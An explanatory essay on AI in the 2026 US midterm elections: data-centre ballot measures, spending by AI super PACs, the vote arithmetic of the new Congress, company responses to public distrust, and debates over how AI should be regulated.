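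Hashim's view fits the evidence better. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the same AP poll were exhausted and exasperated by Trump, which could explain a national swing even if AI had no effect. To support The Information's claim, researchers would need to show that Democrats gained more where they campaigned on AI than in similar places where they didn't.

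### Votes on data centres

Distrust affected policy most clearly where voters could decide AI questions directly. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres and wrote that all but one went against the data centres. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter. Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centres seeking tax breaks. Semafor counted more than 30 localities in nine states that had voted for bans, temporary halts or other limits.

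Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these results don't gauge national opinion. But they are consistent with the Annenberg survey, and they are binding. Hashim also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. That forecast depends on what states do as well as towns.

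Voters may not want to stop data centre construction altogether. Russell and colleagues tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres. The first was that companies should build them but protect consumers and the environment, and pay their fair share. It beat the argument by 44 points, while the second, that construction should slow or stop, beat it by only four. Opposition has grown since then, and a local measure may not offer voters the compromise in the first reply.

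### What the campaign money bought

Sledge found that two networks of political groups spent $50.7 million on the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that replace state ones. The other, Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants states to keep their powers and wants AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced models. The networks spent $21.3 million of the total supporting or opposing one Democrat in New York, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI.

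Bores lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have thought that money achieves more in a primary, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known.

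Leading the Future's candidate lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race the group entered, according to Hashim. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed also lost, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Public First is a rival, and Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so their defeats are weak evidence of how voters reacted to AI money, particularly as many of the adverts never mentioned AI.

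The AI industry's political spending can still influence Congress. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that politicians may fear angering an industry that is likely to spend again. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, thought the industry's political groups mainly helped candidates who already agreed with them. In Texas, Leading the Future's affiliate helped three such candidates win Republican primaries. Supporting sympathetic candidates in safe seats gives an industry allies in Congress whether or not the public trusts it.

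### From votes to laws

Policies with strong majority support often fail to become law. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks won only 54 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60. Similarly, members of the Congress elected in 2024 introduced hundreds of bills on AI, but Republican leaders showed little interest in regulating it, and none of the bills had become law as of March 2026, The Texas Tribune reported.

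The same obstacles have also protected existing rules. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to limit state AI laws through a budget bill. He seemed to have reached a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she abandoned it within a day and the attempt collapsed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

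State laws can also become weaker before they take effect. In December 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor had "gutted" the RAISE Act, Bores's bill on the most advanced AI models. She wanted it to resemble California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. About 60% of American voters wanted more AI regulation that month. But pollsters rarely ask about the clauses that governors and lobbyists negotiate over, so a politician can satisfy a general demand for "more regulation" with a fairly weak law.

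The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. WilmerHale gives the Democrats 256 of the 435 seats in the House and 55 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need different amounts of Republican help at each stage:

| Task | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 5 |
| Override a presidential veto | 290 in the House, 67 in the Senate | 34 in the House, 12 in the Senate |

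The president's signature is therefore the main obstacle. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thinks it could require tests and government approval for the most powerful models. He also thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat, but says this is far from certain. Analysts still expect investment in AI to remain strong, according to Revell (2026) in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

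Congress can investigate companies without the president's agreement. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that AI and data centres will feature prominently in congressional investigations, and that committees will probably issue subpoenas (legal orders for documents or testimony) early in 2027. WilmerHale expects questions about how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Many of the inquiries would also examine the Trump administration, including its approval of chip sales to China, so distrust of AI companies is only one of the motives.

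### How companies have responded

AI companies have responded to low trust partly by asking for regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and argues that they later changed course. Anthropic still campaigns for mandatory safety testing, although its critics accuse it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Many Americans suspect that companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves, so a company's support for a bill may reduce trust in the bill rather than increase trust in the company.

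Companies have also divided over campaign spending. Anthropic barred the nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its donation on elections, while Amodei himself gave $1 million to the Public First network. A group backed by Meta, which owns data centres in Texas, spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries there.

Another response concerns electricity bills. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported in early 2026 that the Trump administration had drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centres. This would address the most common complaint that Russell and colleagues found. But residents would have to trust companies to keep to it, and Anthropic has dropped its own voluntary pledge to pause training.

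WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice makes legal sense because investigators could use a broken promise as evidence against the company. But it may encourage companies to make fewer or vaguer promises. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a specific commitment that outsiders can enforce is better evidence of integrity than a general statement of concern.

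### Overdue oversight or the wrong risks

Merchant welcomes the opposition to data centres and thinks it should go further. The AI Now Institute also argues that campaigners should connect AI to issues in people's everyday lives and treat the industry as a political opponent. Both believe that companies gained power over work, information and electricity without asking the public, and that public anger is now providing the oversight that governments failed to provide.

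LawAI, a research institute, offers a partial reply that it calls "radical optionality". It wants governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the expertise, sources of information and legal powers to act later. Public anger might help secure funding for this capacity, but it is harder to explain in a campaign advert than a ban is. Merchant could answer that governments have had years to build it and that companies are constructing data centres now.

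The opposite worry is that distrust produces rules aimed at the wrong risks. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, made this argument about risk regulation in general in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He thought public alarm pushed Congress and regulators to spend heavily on small but frightening risks while neglecting larger ones, and he proposed giving more authority to a group of experts protected from political pressure. One reply, based on Slovic's findings on dread, is that people also care whether anyone can control a risk, and experts have no special authority to decide how much that should matter.

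The Annenberg surveys give some support to Breyer's worry in the case of AI. The table shows how people expected AI to affect several areas of life over the next ten years.

| Area | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% |
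| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |

Limits on data centres mainly address the last two rows, where fewer people expect harm. They do little for privacy, and they don't require anyone to test a dangerous model. The figure for utility costs comes from the spring and the others from the summer, when opposition to data centres was higher. But the difference in timing doesn't easily explain such a wide gap between the figures for privacy and utility costs.

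This mismatch may reflect what voters can decide more than what they fear. A town controls how people use its land, but it can't inspect OpenAI's models or write a national privacy law. Data centres may also be a reasonable target for people who want AI to develop more slowly, because developers need enormous computing power to train their models. Local bans will slow development less if companies can build the same data centres elsewhere.
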